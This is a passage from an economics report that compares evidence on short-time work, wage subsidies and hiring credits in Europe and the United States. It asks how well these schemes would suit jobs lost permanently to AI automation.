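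**Replacement rate.** If the benefit is too low, workers resist the cut or look for other jobs, and those with the most valuable skills will usually find one first. If it is too high, they have less reason to object when an employer cuts hours that were still worth working. At 100 per cent, the machinist would get two days off a week without losing any pay. During the pandemic, Germany raised the rate for people who had lost at least half their hours, to 70 per cent from the fourth month and 80 per cent from the seventh. A cap like Italy's saves money but gives the least protection to the better-paid workers whom a company may find hardest to replace.

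**The employer's share of the cost** discourages companies from claiming for work that still has value. When Germany refunded all social contributions in 2020, the cost of an unworked hour at the pump maker would have fallen from €5.50 to zero. The company would then have gained by cutting any hour whose output was worth less than €21, instead of €15.50. But companies short of cash are the most likely to need the scheme, and a high charge at the start could drive them to dismiss people instead. Fitzenberger and colleagues at the employment agency's research institute want employers to pay a larger share the longer they claim.

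**Experience rating** means charging an employer more if it has used the scheme heavily in the past. It targets companies that claim repeatedly, for instance because their trade has a slack season every year. Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest that heavy users should pay higher contributions or return some of the money once business is normal. Collecting the money later preserves a company's cash during a crisis, but a company that goes bankrupt never pays. Experience rating can also deter employers who expect to need help for a long time, and in the United States it removes much of short-time work's advantage over layoffs.

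A maximum duration stops a government from paying indefinitely for work that won't return. It hurts companies whose orders come back just after the limit, and governments tend to lengthen it in recessions. Germany allowed up to 28 months in the pandemic. The trade union federation DGB supported the current 24-month limit because it lets companies plan ahead and keep experienced staff. Fitzenberger and colleagues opposed it, arguing that German industry's problems are largely structural and that an earlier extension had not raised employment.

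Extensions are hard to reconcile with the requirement that the loss of work be temporary. Switzerland raised its limit on short-time work benefits from 12 to 18 months until the end of July 2026. Its government could do so only if official forecasts showed no labour market recovery over the next 12 months, according to *Verlängerung der Höchstbezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitsentschädigung um sechs Monate* (2025). Such a forecast can justify longer support in a long recession, but it also suggests that some of the jobs are less likely to return.

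**Bans on dismissal** prevent an employer from taking the money and then cutting the jobs. Neither Germany nor Italy has a general ban, although the German benefit ends for anyone under notice. Suppose a government prohibited dismissals for six months after the subsidy ended. The machinist costs about €3,600 a month at full hours. If her managers think there is a one-in-three chance that the orders never return, leaving her with nothing to do, the ban has an expected cost of €7,200. Managers who are confident of a recovery would still apply, and those who expect the jobs to disappear would not. But a ban would also deter companies that are unsure, which may be most companies in the first weeks of a crisis.

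**Training duties** are meant to make use of the free hours, especially when workers may need to change jobs. Few workers train when they don't have to. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5 per cent of Germans on short-time work used the time for vocational training. The government later refunded part of the social contributions of companies that offered training, but few companies responded. Courses are hard to fit around hours that change every month, and employers may want workers back at short notice if an order arrives.

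Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest linking training to the benefit only after about six months, because making it compulsory from the first day would slow applications. They add that there is no reliable evidence yet on how well such rules work. If the machinist's work has gone for good, the training that would help her most would prepare her for a job somewhere else, so her employer also has little reason to choose it.

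## Did job-retention subsidies save jobs, and at what cost?

French firms that used short-time work in 2009 shed more staff than other firms, and more of them had gone into liquidation by the end of 2010. But firms apply for short-time work because they are losing business, so these firms would probably have done worse than others even without the scheme. To find out how many jobs a subsidy saved, researchers need to compare its users with equally troubled firms that did not get it.

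The best comparisons come from the 2008–09 financial crisis and the pandemic. In both, employers and governments expected most of the lost work to return, which favours retention subsidies.

### France in 2009

Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, used the fact that a French firm could miss out on the subsidy simply because of its location. Firms apply to a labour office in their département, one of 95 local districts. In 2008, approval rates ranged from 45 to 100 per cent across these offices. Offices with low approval rates also tended to answer slowly and to refuse firms that they later accepted, which suggests poor administration more than weak applicants.

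Cahuc and colleagues studied 257,324 firms, each with a single site and more than four employees. They compared firms in places where approval was easy to get with firms facing similar local slumps in places where it was hard. Across all firms, they could not distinguish the effect on employment from zero. They also sorted the firms into five groups by how much each was likely to cut working hours. In the worst-hit group, where the predicted cut averaged 12 per cent among participating firms, the scheme saved 0.6 jobs for every worker enrolled. In the other four groups, they detected no effect on employment, although people worked fewer hours.

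A printing firm that has lost 5 per cent of its orders would normally put up with some idle time and keep everyone. If the state pays for idle hours, the firm can send people home early on Fridays and claim the subsidy. This saves the firm money, but nobody's job was in danger. A firm that has lost half its orders can't afford so much idle time, so the subsidy may save some of its jobs.

In the worst-hit group, each job saved cost the government €2,700 in 2009, or 7 per cent of a year's labour cost. Including the government's payments to firms in the other four groups raises the cost per job saved to 45 per cent of a year's labour cost.

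Cahuc and colleagues conclude that short-time work saves jobs more cheaply than a general wage subsidy, which they estimate costs 100 to 200 per cent of a year's labour cost per job. They calculated that range from the elasticity of labour demand, not from a real programme. If the elasticity is 0.5, a subsidy worth 1 per cent of payroll raises employment by 0.5 per cent, so each extra job costs twice the annual labour cost. If the elasticity is 1, each extra job costs one year's labour cost. The French estimate for short-time work is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 175 per cent that overlaps the range for wage subsidies. Short-time work was probably cheaper, but the difference could be much smaller than the gap between the central estimates.

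The estimated effect in the worst-hit firms, 0.6 jobs saved per worker enrolled, is surprisingly large. The average French short-time worker lost 135 hours in 2009, about 8 per cent of a working year, so it would take about twelve such workers to lose the hours of one full-time job. Workers in the worst-hit firms presumably lost more hours than average, and a small payment can persuade an employer to keep staff if it expects orders to recover. Even so, the €2,700 figure may be too low.

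VoxEU's *When short-time work works* reports that an earlier version of the research estimated an average of 0.2 jobs saved per short-time worker across all users. In *Short-time work is an efficient job-saving policy*, Nevoux (2019) estimated that close to 30,000 jobs were saved in total over 2009 and 2010, all on permanent contracts.

The French scheme was cheap for taxpayers partly because employers paid much of the benefit. A worker earning €14 an hour received €8.40 for each hour not worked. At the basic rate for firms with up to 250 employees, the state refunded the employer €3.84 of that, and the employer paid the other €4.56.

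The gains seem to have lasted. At the end of 2011, the worst-hit firms that had used the scheme were still ahead of similar firms that had not, and the profitability of users in general had returned to its pre-crisis level. Users were no more likely to survive than other firms, so the scheme does not appear to have propped up businesses that were about to fail. In a revised version of the study, Cahuc and colleagues conclude that the scheme saved the government more money than it cost.

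### Switzerland in two crises

Swiss cantons decide on applications for short-time work, and some are stricter than others. In *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) compared establishments that got approval with those that were refused. They estimate that without the scheme, the 7,857 establishments that joined it in 2009 would have dismissed 20,600 more people into unemployment by 2012, or two to three per establishment and 0.47 per cent of the Swiss labour force.

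Most of these dismissals would have come within a few months of the application, and more than a third of the people affected would have become long-term unemployed. The difference was still there in 2012, so the scheme had prevented dismissals and not just delayed them. Kopp and Siegenthaler add that savings on unemployment benefits may have covered the scheme's full cost.

The pandemic made the same comparison harder. In March 2019 the cantons received 67 applications and approved about half. In March 2020 they received 155,087 and approved 97.6 per cent. With so few refusals, this method cannot measure what the scheme achieved in the first lockdown. In *Kurzarbeit während der COVID-19-Krise* (2026), Dibiasi, Gurtner and colleagues, including Kopp and Siegenthaler, therefore concentrated on the second winter, from October 2020 to June 2021. They compared 37,470 approved establishments with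 2,734 similar ones that a canton had refused.

Approval for short-time work had saved 0.64 full-time jobs per establishment by the end of 2022, or about 11 per cent of the workforce. It also raised the establishment's chance of survival by around 10.5 percentage points. About one job was saved for every four workers on short time, which suggests that many of the subsidised jobs were not at risk. Each job saved cost CHF 33,500, or CHF 26,400 after deducting savings on unemployment benefits. These figures apply to borderline cases, where one canton might approve an application and another refuse it. The scheme may have done more for firms with an obvious need, which almost always got the money.

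Workers gained less than the number of jobs saved might suggest. Over two years, employees of establishments approved for the subsidy earned about 0.6 of a month's pay more than employees of those refused it. The difference in earnings disappeared after roughly 18 months because the economy recovered quickly and people who had lost their jobs found others. The approved establishments still had more staff by then, but the workers they would have dismissed were mostly no better off for having kept their jobs. When new jobs are plentiful, a subsidy that saves a job may spare the worker only a few months without pay.

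Dibiasi and colleagues estimate that workers' income gains from Swiss short-time work during the pandemic equalled about 71 per cent of its net cost, roughly half the ratio before the pandemic. They found similar gains in both periods, so higher spending probably explains most of the difference. The government had simplified claims and, for part of the pandemic, replaced 100 per cent of low earners' lost pay instead of the usual 80.

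German results for the pandemic are weaker. Kagerl (2024) found that employment was 3 to 4 per cent higher at firms that used the scheme, after adjusting for less productive firms being more likely to use it, but the difference soon vanished. Brinkmann and colleagues found that employers tended to use short time for workers who would probably have stayed anyway.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

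In 2020 the United States set up the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small businesses about $800 billion and wrote off almost all of it. A firm could borrow roughly two and a half times its monthly payroll, and it did not have to repay the loan if it spent most of the money on wages and kept its staff. First-time borrowers did not have to show that their sales had fallen.

Autor, Cho and colleagues report in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022) that the programme reached nearly all of its market within two months and that 94 percent of small businesses eventually received at least one loan, which left few small firms without a loan to serve as a comparison. But Congress had limited the loans to firms below a certain size, 500 employees in most industries. In a companion paper, *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata*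 (2022), the same researchers used payroll records to compare firms on either side of the limit.

They found that the programme raised employment at eligible firms by 2 to 5 per cent at its peak in mid-2020, and by 0 to 3 per cent in the rest of the year. That amounted to 3.6 million jobs in mid-May and 1.4 million by the end of December. Over 14 months the programme preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (a job-year is one job for one year). Each job-year cost $169,000 to $258,000, or 3.4 to 5.2 times median annual earnings.

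Rittenberg, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, explains the calculation. The first two rounds of the programme made $510 billion available. Dividing this by 1.98 million job-years gives the higher cost of about $258,000 per job-year. The lower cost assumes the programme had a larger effect at firms with fewer than 50 employees, which raises the total to 3 million job-years. Pay and benefits averaged $58,200 a year, so only 23 to 34 per cent of the money supported jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. The other $335 billion to $395 billion went to business owners, creditors, suppliers and others.

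The size of the loans largely explains this result. A firm with 100 employees could borrow the equivalent of one worker's pay for 250 months, or nearly 21 years. If the loan raised employment by 5 per cent for a full year, the top of the range for the programme's peak, the firm would keep five extra people at a cost of more than four years' pay each.

Some of the remaining money helped businesses pay rent and debts, and it may have kept some of them open. A cost-per-job figure leaves out these benefits. But the loan was a gift to the many recipients that were in no danger of closing.

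Autor and colleagues argue that the government could not have done much better at the time, because it had no administrative system for identifying firms in distress. Other rich countries had such systems and could direct their money more precisely.

### Furlough, JobKeeper and the Employee Retention Credit

At the height of the pandemic, retention schemes supported a third of all workers in OECD countries, as Linden and colleagues note. Most of continental Europe expanded existing short-time work schemes, while Britain, Australia and Ireland created new wage subsidies. Linden and colleagues attribute the new subsidies to the three countries' low, flat unemployment benefits. Short-time work normally pays at a similar rate to unemployment benefits, which would not have been enough for middle earners in these countries.

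Britain's furlough scheme initially paid 80 per cent of an employee's wages, up to £2,500 a month, as long as the employee did no work for the firm. Employers did not have to prove a fall in sales, so the ban on working was the safeguard against claims from busy firms. It also meant that a restaurant with enough customers for half its staff had to send some home completely instead of giving everyone half a week. From July 2020, employers could bring people back part-time and claim for the hours they still didn't work, which made furlough much more like short-time work.

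Australia's JobKeeper had no such safeguard. It initially paid employers a flat A$1,500 a fortnight for each eligible employee, so a regular casual working one shift a week brought the employer as much as a full-time worker. Employers generally qualified by forecasting a 30 per cent fall in turnover, and in the first six months they could keep claiming even if turnover never fell that far. This got money to firms before their accounts showed any damage, but it also let JobKeeper subsidise employees working their usual hours at firms that had already recovered.

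The United States also introduced the Employee Retention Credit, a tax credit for employers that had to suspend business or had lost much of their revenue. It covered half of an employee's first $10,000 of pay in 2020, and 70 per cent of the first $10,000 in each of the first three quarters of 2021. Employers could claim it years later by amending their payroll tax returns, and an industry of advisers emerged to file claims for a share of the refund. The credit cost more than $200 billion, far more than officially forecast. In September 2023 the tax authority stopped processing new claims because so many appeared improper.

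Even an honest late claim was unlikely to have saved a job. A refund in 2023 could affect an employer's decision in 2020 only if the employer knew about the credit at the time and was counting on it. A firm that first heard of the credit from an adviser in 2022 had already decided which workers to keep.

### Why the cost per job varies so much

| Scheme | What the money covered | Comparison group | Jobs saved | Cost per job |
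|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2009, worst-hit fifth of firms | Hours not worked | Firms where approval was harder to get | 0.6 per short-time worker | €2,700, or 7% of a year's labour cost |
| France, 2009, all users | Hours not worked | Firms where approval was harder to get | About 11% of jobs at users | 45% of a year's labour cost |
| Switzerland, 2009 | Hours not worked | Refused applicants | 20,600 dismissals prevented by 2012 | Possibly nothing, after savings on benefits |
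| Switzerland, October 2020 to June 2021 | Hours not worked | Refused applicants | About 11% of jobs at users | CHF 33,500, or CHF 26,400 after savings on benefits |
| Paycheck Protection Program, 2020–21 | Mainly payroll, worked or not | Firms above the size limit | 2 to 3 million job-years | $169,000 to $258,000, or 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings |

The last column mixes units. The American figure is the cost of keeping one job for one year. The Swiss pandemic figure is the cost per saved job that still existed at the end of 2022, so the cost per year of employment is probably lower than CHF 33,500. The French figure is the subsidies paid in 2009 divided by the number of jobs saved that year, although some of those jobs lasted longer.

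The studies also cover different firms. The American comparison is most reliable for firms with around 500 employees, but most loans went to much smaller ones, which is why the researchers give such a wide range. The French study leaves out companies with more than one site. None of the figures subtracts jobs that unsubsidised competitors may have lost. The French and American costs in the table also don't deduct any savings on unemployment benefits, which would lower them.

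These differences are too small to explain the gap between France and the United States. Most of the gap comes from how much each country paid per supported worker and how many jobs it saved per supported worker. The Swiss pandemic scheme cost CHF 33,500 per job saved and supported four short-time workers for each job saved, which implies a subsidy of about CHF 8,400 per worker. If only one short-time worker in eight had been at risk of losing their job, the same subsidy per worker would have cost CHF 67,000 per job saved.

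The number of jobs saved per supported worker depends heavily on how badly the firm has been hit. In France, short-time work saved 0.6 jobs per supported worker in the worst-hit firms and too few to detect in others, under the same rules and in the same year. The American programme supported almost every small business, from closed cinemas to busy software companies, and saved only 2 to 5 jobs per 100 workers at its peak. Its average therefore included many firms like the French ones where short-time work had no detectable effect.

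The subsidy per worker depends on what the government pays for. Short-time work covers only lost hours, which were less than a fifth of total hours in most French firms that used it. The American loans covered ten or eleven weeks of payroll for every employee. The cost also depends on how much employers contribute. *The Deadweight Loss of Short-Time Work* (Vieira 2024) found that when French governments made the scheme cheaper for firms, its deficit grew and enrolled employees worked fewer hours, while unemployment changed only modestly.

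Firms that claim subsidies repeatedly add to the cost. Nevoux describes French firms that claimed every year, largely to cover their slack season, and gained the most from reforms in 2012 and 2013 that made the scheme more generous. She estimates the resulting loss of national output at about €40 million in 2014, half of what these firms received.

A government that needs to act within days has less chance to target its money. Swiss officials had been refusing about half of applications, then suddenly began approving nearly all of them. In France, the labour ministry had examined 3,000 applications by the end of June 2020 and suspected fraud in 850. Some firms had claimed for staff who were working from home, and others had claimed more than they paid their employees. This share is not a reliable estimate of fraud across the whole scheme, because inspectors may have picked suspicious cases.

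Slower checks would also have put jobs at risk, since most of the dismissals that the Swiss scheme prevented in 2009 would have come soon after the application. The United States spent heavily to get payments out quickly because it had to build a programme from almost nothing. A country that already runs a short-time work scheme can pay quickly and still limit payments to lost hours.

Cahuc and colleagues suggest improving targeting by paying the subsidy only when each employee loses a substantial number of hours, since small cuts rarely mean that a job is at risk. A printing firm that sends people home early on Fridays, for example, would get nothing. The rule would need careful design, because a firm could meet it by concentrating all the cuts on a few people.

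The French results also depend on which firms applied. In Cahuc and colleagues' model, employers that expect work to return have good reason to keep staff on short hours, while those that expect a permanent loss prefer to dismiss them at once. The low cost of saving jobs in the worst-hit French firms may therefore apply only to employers that have lost a lot of work but expect it to return.

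## What happens when the lost work does not come back?

Of the well-studied cases, Italy's is probably the closest to automation. When the financial crisis reached the country in 2008, employers expected a temporary slump, but the euro-area debt crisis then caused a second recession. By 2013 almost 5 per cent of the workforce was on short-time work, and a scheme meant to preserve jobs through a temporary shock was subsidising them through a persistent one.

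### Italy's double recession

Giupponi and Landais could measure what the Italian scheme did because its rules, which date from the 1970s, can allow some firms to use it and exclude others in the same narrow industry. Eligibility depends partly on a code that each firm receives when it registers with the social security institute. Among producers of seeds and beans, for example, cooperatives and consortia get a qualifying code and other firms don't. A firm with a qualifying code also needs more than 15 full-time-equivalent employees.

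Giupponi and Landais compared firms above and below the 15-employee limit, using firms with roughly 5 to 25 employees. Other rules, including those on dismissal, also change at 15 employees, but they change for all firms, whatever their code. To isolate the effect of short-time work, the researchers therefore subtracted the gap between larger and smaller firms without a qualifying code from the same gap among firms with one.

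Firms that joined the scheme cut hours per worker by 40 per cent and employed about 45 per cent more people than they otherwise would have. Hourly pay did not change. For example, a workshop that would have shrunk from 20 people to 14 would keep all 20, each working 24 hours a week instead of 40. Together they would work 480 hours a week, compared with 560 for the 14 full-time workers. Most of the gain in employment came from fewer departures rather than more hiring. It went to permanent staff, while the number of people on fixed-term contracts fell.

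Firms normally claimed the subsidy for 12 months, and their extra jobs disappeared once it ended. In France, by contrast, the worst-hit firms that had used short-time work in 2009 were still ahead of similar firms at the end of 2011.

Short-time work protected Italian workers for a year. While on it, they lost about a quarter of their hours but only 18 per cent of their income, and they had much more to live on than similar workers who had just been laid off. Two years later, their income was only 65 to 70 per cent of its earlier level, and they were barely better off than those laid off at the start. This comparison can't prove cause and effect, because the firms that used the scheme were in unusual trouble. But Giupponi and Landais also compared permanent and temporary staff in the same firms. The temporary staff were much less likely to be put on short time, and the comparison again showed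 that the scheme helped at first but not afterwards.

The outcome depended heavily on the employer. Firms in the least productive quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to enrol in short-time work as those in the most productive quarter. These low-productivity firms made deeper cuts in hours, saved few if any jobs and were no more likely to survive. Three years later, their workers had no more employment or income than people laid off by similarly unproductive firms. At highly productive firms, workers on short time ended up clearly better off than people laid off by similar firms.

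Short-time work is designed to attract firms that are doing badly, because it benefits only employers that lose little useful work by cutting hours. In a short slump, most of these firms are sound businesses waiting for orders, but in a long one they include many that were already struggling.

### The cost to other firms

If weak firms keep their workers, stronger firms nearby may find it harder to hire. To test this, Giupponi and Landais compared more than 600 local labour markets, using the share of workers whose firms had been eligible before the crisis to predict how many would go on short time. For each additional percentage point of workers on short time, firms outside the scheme employed 0.94 per cent fewer people. These firms hired less, and productivity growth in the area was about 2 per cent lower.

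The researchers also calculate that for each job saved, the scheme reduced employment at firms outside it by only 0.03 jobs. This is hard to reconcile with a 0.94 per cent fall in employment, which would amount to far more jobs unless those firms employed very few people. Short-time work probably did slow hiring elsewhere, but it is uncertain by how much.

Giupponi and Landais then built a model of the Italian labour market and estimated that, without short-time work, unemployment would have been 1.8 percentage points higher during the recession and productivity about 2 per cent higher. The scheme cut employment at productive firms by about 10 per cent and raised it at unproductive ones by almost 50 per cent.

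Without the scheme, fewer people would have been working but each would have produced more, so the two effects on national output very roughly cancel out. That looks like a reasonable trade-off in a recession, because the scheme spread work and income more widely with little loss of output. The trade-off would get worse in a permanent shock. People who lose their jobs gradually find others, so the scheme prevents less and less unemployment, but it lowers productivity for as long as the payments last.

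The drag may be smaller than these estimates suggest. In *Job reallocation from the 80s to the COVID-19 crisis and beyond*, Citino, Di Porto and colleagues (2024) studied how many Italian jobs appear and disappear beyond what the change in total employment requires. Within industries, this reshuffling fell from about 20 to 15 per cent of employment in the pandemic. It fell more where short-time work was more common, though they can't show that short-time work caused the drop. They also cite research suggesting that reshuffling within industries contributes little to productivity growth. If so, slowing it does less harm.

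### Six more months in Germany

When work is slow to return, governments usually let firms claim for longer. On 7 December 2012 Germany's labour minister, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that she was raising the limit on short-time work from 6 to 12 months. Less than two weeks earlier she had publicly rejected any change, so employers could not have planned for it. A firm that had started short-time work in July 2012 could now continue into 2013, but one that had started in May had already used up its six months.

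Brinkmann and colleagues compared firms on either side of that cut-off. A year after short-time work began, the share of workers without a job was 0.3 percentage points lower at firms that got the extension, with a standard error of 1 point. The true effect could plausibly be between a fall of 2.3 points and a rise of 1.7. The study therefore found no sign that the extra six months prevented unemployment, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

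Workers at firms with the extension were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be with the same employer after a year, and correspondingly less likely to be at another firm. That estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it fits the general pattern when German firms ran out of short-time work. Their staff began to leave faster, and nearly all the additional leavers went straight to another job. The monthly risk of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points and hardly changed even in regions with high unemployment.

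The extension had a much clearer effect on pay. Over four years, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more for workers whose firms got the additional six months. Average wages at firms starting short-time work in 2012 rose by about 11 per cent over the same period, so this is a big difference. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that firms without the extension kept their staff by holding down pay. Firms did this most where high unemployment left workers with few alternatives, or where the firms themselves had little access to cash.

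The extra six months therefore worked mainly as a pay subsidy for workers who would have kept their jobs anyway.

Brinkmann and colleagues had data on which individuals went on short-time work during the pandemic. Their December 2025 results show that employers used it more for workers who were otherwise less likely to stay. Those workers did stay more often, but most of the additional stayers would otherwise have moved to another firm rather than become unemployed.

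### Why the results differ

Italian short-time work saved many jobs for a year, while the German extension had no detectable effect on jobs. A likely reason is that wages are more flexible in Germany. In Italy, industry-wide agreements set minimum pay for almost every private-sector worker. If the value of a worker's output falls below her wage, her employer can't easily cut her pay, so it dismisses her unless the state steps in. In Germany, managers and works councils can agree to hold down wages in return for job security.

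Brinkmann and colleagues model firms hit by a fall in productivity. When every firm can renegotiate pay, a longer subsidy raises employment by only about 1 percentage point. If 5 per cent of firms cannot cut pay in each period, the same subsidy raises it by nearly 10 points. The model is too stylised to predict the size of the effect in a real economy, but it shows that a little wage rigidity can greatly increase a subsidy's effect on employment.

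The German data are consistent with this. Brinkmann and colleagues grouped firms by industry, region and size. In groups where firms without the extension had held down wages more, those firms had lost fewer jobs relative to firms with it. Employment was about 8.6 per cent higher for every 10 per cent that wages were lower.

Part of the difference also comes from what the researchers measured. The Italian study estimates the effect of having short-time work at all, whereas the German one estimates the effect of six more months for firms that already had six. The first months probably matter most, because that is when a firm in sudden trouble dismisses people. Germany's downturn in 2012 was also mild.

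### A subsidy or unemployment benefits for a shrinking sector?

If a subsidy keeps workers from moving to better jobs as quickly, a government could let the old jobs end and support the workers instead. *Sectoral Shocks, Reallocation, and Labor Market Policies* (Garcia-Cabo, Lipinska and Navarro, 2022) compares these approaches in a model with two sectors, where productivity suddenly falls in one of them. Workers build up skills in their job and lose them if they are dismissed for good. They can look for work in the other sector, but moving takes time.

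The researchers made one version of the model resemble the United States and another resemble the euro area. The versions differ mainly in how quickly unemployed people find work. Each month, 45 per cent do so in the American version and 20 per cent in the European one. The government can either increase unemployment benefits for about four months or subsidise wages in the affected sector for a year. Each policy costs about 1 per cent of annual GDP.

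The table shows each group's losses from the slump as a percentage of what it would otherwise have had over the following ten years. The total also includes government spending.

| Economy and policy | Workers' consumption | Firms' profits | Government cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no extra help | 0.25% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 0.85% |
| United States, higher unemployment benefits | 0.05% | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.77% |
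| United States, wage subsidy | 0.22% | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| Euro area, no extra help | 0.13% | 0.58% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Euro area, higher unemployment benefits | 0.07% | 0.67% | 0.14% | 0.87% |
| Euro area, wage subsidy | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.13% | 0.69% |

Garcia-Cabo and colleagues find that unemployment benefits do slightly better than wage subsidies overall in the United States, where workers soon find jobs in the healthy sector. Subsidies do better in the euro area, where a lost job takes longer to replace, because they protect profits and the comparison counts a gain to firms the same as a gain to workers. Workers themselves do better with higher unemployment benefits in both economies, so a government that cared more about their incomes could reasonably choose benefits in either one.

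The model is less informative about automation because every slump in it eventually ends. In the main experiment, the affected sector recovers a quarter of its remaining loss each month, so more than half the loss is gone within three months. The researchers also tried a much slower recovery in the American version, with half the loss remaining after nearly three years, and the subsidy, which still lasted only a year, did about as well as before. They did not model longer subsidies, and they warn that these could keep workers in the wrong industries if the decline is permanent.

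Their subsidy also covers about 4 per cent of the wage bill at every active firm in the sector, whether or not its workers are short of work, so it should cost more for each job saved than real short-time work. But short-time work may replace efforts employers would have made themselves. *Labour Market Reallocation Effects of COVID-19 Policies in Spain* finds that short-time work steadied unemployment in Spain but led employers to keep fewer idle workers at their own expense, and slowed workers' moves out of the hardest-hit industries.

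### Schemes built for permanent change

Some European governments have tried to adapt short-time work to jobs that are changing permanently. Their schemes differ mainly in whether the worker is supposed to stay with her employer.

Since April 2024, Germany's Qualifizierungsgeld, or qualification allowance, has paid people while they retrain for a different job at the same company. They receive the same share of their lost net pay as workers on short-time work, and their employer pays for the course. At least a fifth of the company's staff must need retraining because of structural change, or a tenth if it has fewer than 250 employees. The employer also needs an agreement with its works council or a union, but a written declaration is enough if it has fewer than ten staff.

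This should suit a company that is automating successfully, because it doesn't have to show a lack of orders. An insurer with 1,000 staff could use it if 200 of them needed new skills because of AI. But only about 350 workers in Germany used the allowance between April 2024 and December 2025, according to the government's answers to questions from the Green party in the Bundestag's *Stand der Planungen für eine Modernisierung der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2026). The government said more companies planned to use it, but that it was too early to judge the effect on jobs.

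The conditions probably explain some of the low take-up. A company with 1,000 employees that automates the work of 50 clerks falls well short of the threshold. It would also have to pay for long courses and know in advance which jobs it will need to fill. If it can hire someone who already has the skills, retraining a clerk may not be worth the trouble, even when the state covers much of her pay.

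Germany's transfer companies are for workers who are expected to leave their employer. An employer planning a major restructuring can offer staff a temporary contract with a separate company, which helps them train and look for jobs but has no ordinary work for them. The employment agency pays these workers a form of short-time work benefit for up to a year. Longer courses can continue after that under certain conditions.

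Far more people use this kind of help. In 2025, 478 transfer measures began, with about 39,000 planned participants. These figures mainly cover advice and job-search support for people facing dismissal, so they do not show how many joined a transfer company or how many found work. Still, they suggest that German employers are much more willing to use public money to help staff leave than to retrain them for another job in the company.

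Spain's RED Mechanism has a version for industries undergoing permanent change. The cabinet can activate it for a particular industry for up to a year, then extend it twice by six months each time. It activated the mechanism for vehicle manufacturing in December 2024, with effect from 1 January 2025. BOE's *Orden PJC/654/2026, de 29 de junio* (2026) contains the second and last extension the law allows, which runs until 31 December 2026.

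A vehicle maker can cut hours or suspend contracts under the mechanism only if its workforce has shrunk by more than 25 per cent and, on average, more than 30 per cent of its staff were on ordinary short-time work between April 2022 and January 2025. Firms in its supply chain can also apply. Each applicant must submit a retraining plan. Three ministries check the plan, and it takes effect if they raise no objection within 15 days.

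The employer also promises not to dismiss any worker affected by the cuts for two years after they end. This is demanding in an industry where the government describes the changes as permanent. If a worker's old job is gone, the company must find her another or pay her for two years without work. If it wants to cut her hours again in that period, it must explain its industrial plan and say when she will return to normal work.

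Although the mechanism exists for permanent change, it assumes that each worker will be needed again. This can make sense for a car plant between models, where an engine fitter could learn to assemble batteries. It makes less sense for a job that has no successor, and employers who can't foresee one probably won't use the mechanism. *El Mecanismo RED tras sus primeros años de vigencia* (Gimeno Díaz de Atauri, 2026) describes its practical application as limited after more than four years in force.

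Italy's New Skills Fund, set up in 2020, pays for training time rather than for a lack of work, so busy companies can take part, as they can in Germany's qualification allowance. A company agrees with employee representatives to turn some working hours into training, and the fund refunds labour costs for those hours. The risk is deadweight, since many growing companies would have trained their staff anyway.

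### When the subsidised company is thriving

AI can threaten a job in two different ways. One is that the employer, such as a translation agency, loses customers to competitors that use AI. The agency would then resemble the weak Italian firms, with too little work, too little money and poor prospects, so the Italian evidence applies fairly directly. Short-time work would probably raise the translators' income for about a year but leave them no better off than laid-off colleagues three years later.

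Giupponi and Landais argue that short-time work is most useful when a sound employer wants to keep its staff but can't afford to until business recovers. In Italy, short-time work raised the chance of surviving another year by about 17 per cent at firms that had held relatively little cash before the crisis, but they found no significant effect at firms with more cash. An insurer that replaces its own clerks with AI may be doing very well, and can afford to keep them but has no reason to.

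The insurer's productivity is also not a good reason to expect the good results seen at Italy's productive firms. Those firms stayed viable and still needed at least some of their workers, while the insurer may not need anyone to process claims even if it does well. The Italian results would be more relevant if a clerk moved to another role in the company, such as investigating fraud, but Giupponi and Landais did not study workers who changed roles.

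Keeping workers at their firms may also do less harm to other firms if AI reduces the need for those workers across a whole industry. In Italy, a worker kept at a failing firm was often one that a better firm nearby could have used. Citino and colleagues note that most job moves take place within an industry, because that is where a worker's skills are worth most. When one insurer loses business to another, its clerks can move there too. If every insurer buys similar software within a few years, the clerks may have few jobs to move to.

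That would make layoffs more painful, and in the model by Garcia-Cabo and colleagues, subsidies have the advantage where new jobs are hard to find. But this argument for delaying layoffs depends on something improving before the money runs out. If jobs for claims clerks never return, the clerk faces the same search a year later, and more of her former colleagues may be looking too. The German workers who moved straight into new jobs when short-time work ended had other employers willing to hire them.

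Holding down pay is also unlikely to protect her for long. In Germany, a 5.9 percentage point difference in wage growth over four years seems to have been enough to make up for six months of subsidy. The clerk in the earlier example costs $60,000 a year and her work is worth $10,000 more than that of AI costing $40,000, so her employer gains $10,000 a year by replacing her. If AI gets 40 per cent cheaper in a year, that gain grows to $26,000, or 43 per cent of her cost, and her pay would have to fall by as much to keep her competitive.

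## Do subsidies for new jobs help people who are displaced or never hired?

When a clerk's old job cannot last, the government can subsidize a new one by paying a hiring credit to her next employer or wage insurance to her. The main weakness of Italy's long-running retention subsidies was that they gave companies a reason to keep jobs with no future, and neither of these payments does that. But both work only if another employer has useful work for her.

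### Hiring credits in France, Sweden and the United States

In December 2008, during the financial crisis, the French government offered firms with fewer than ten employees a year's relief from social contributions on new hires. The relief was largest for jobs at the minimum wage and fell to zero at 1.6 times that wage. In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (2019), Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that the relief raised employment and had no effect on wages.

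They attribute much of this success to three features. The credit was unexpected, so firms had not put off hiring to wait for it. It was also temporary, and it covered jobs near the minimum wage, where pay adjusts slowly, so employers kept the subsidy and had a reason to hire. In their simulations, a permanent credit for jobs with flexible wages cost far more per job.

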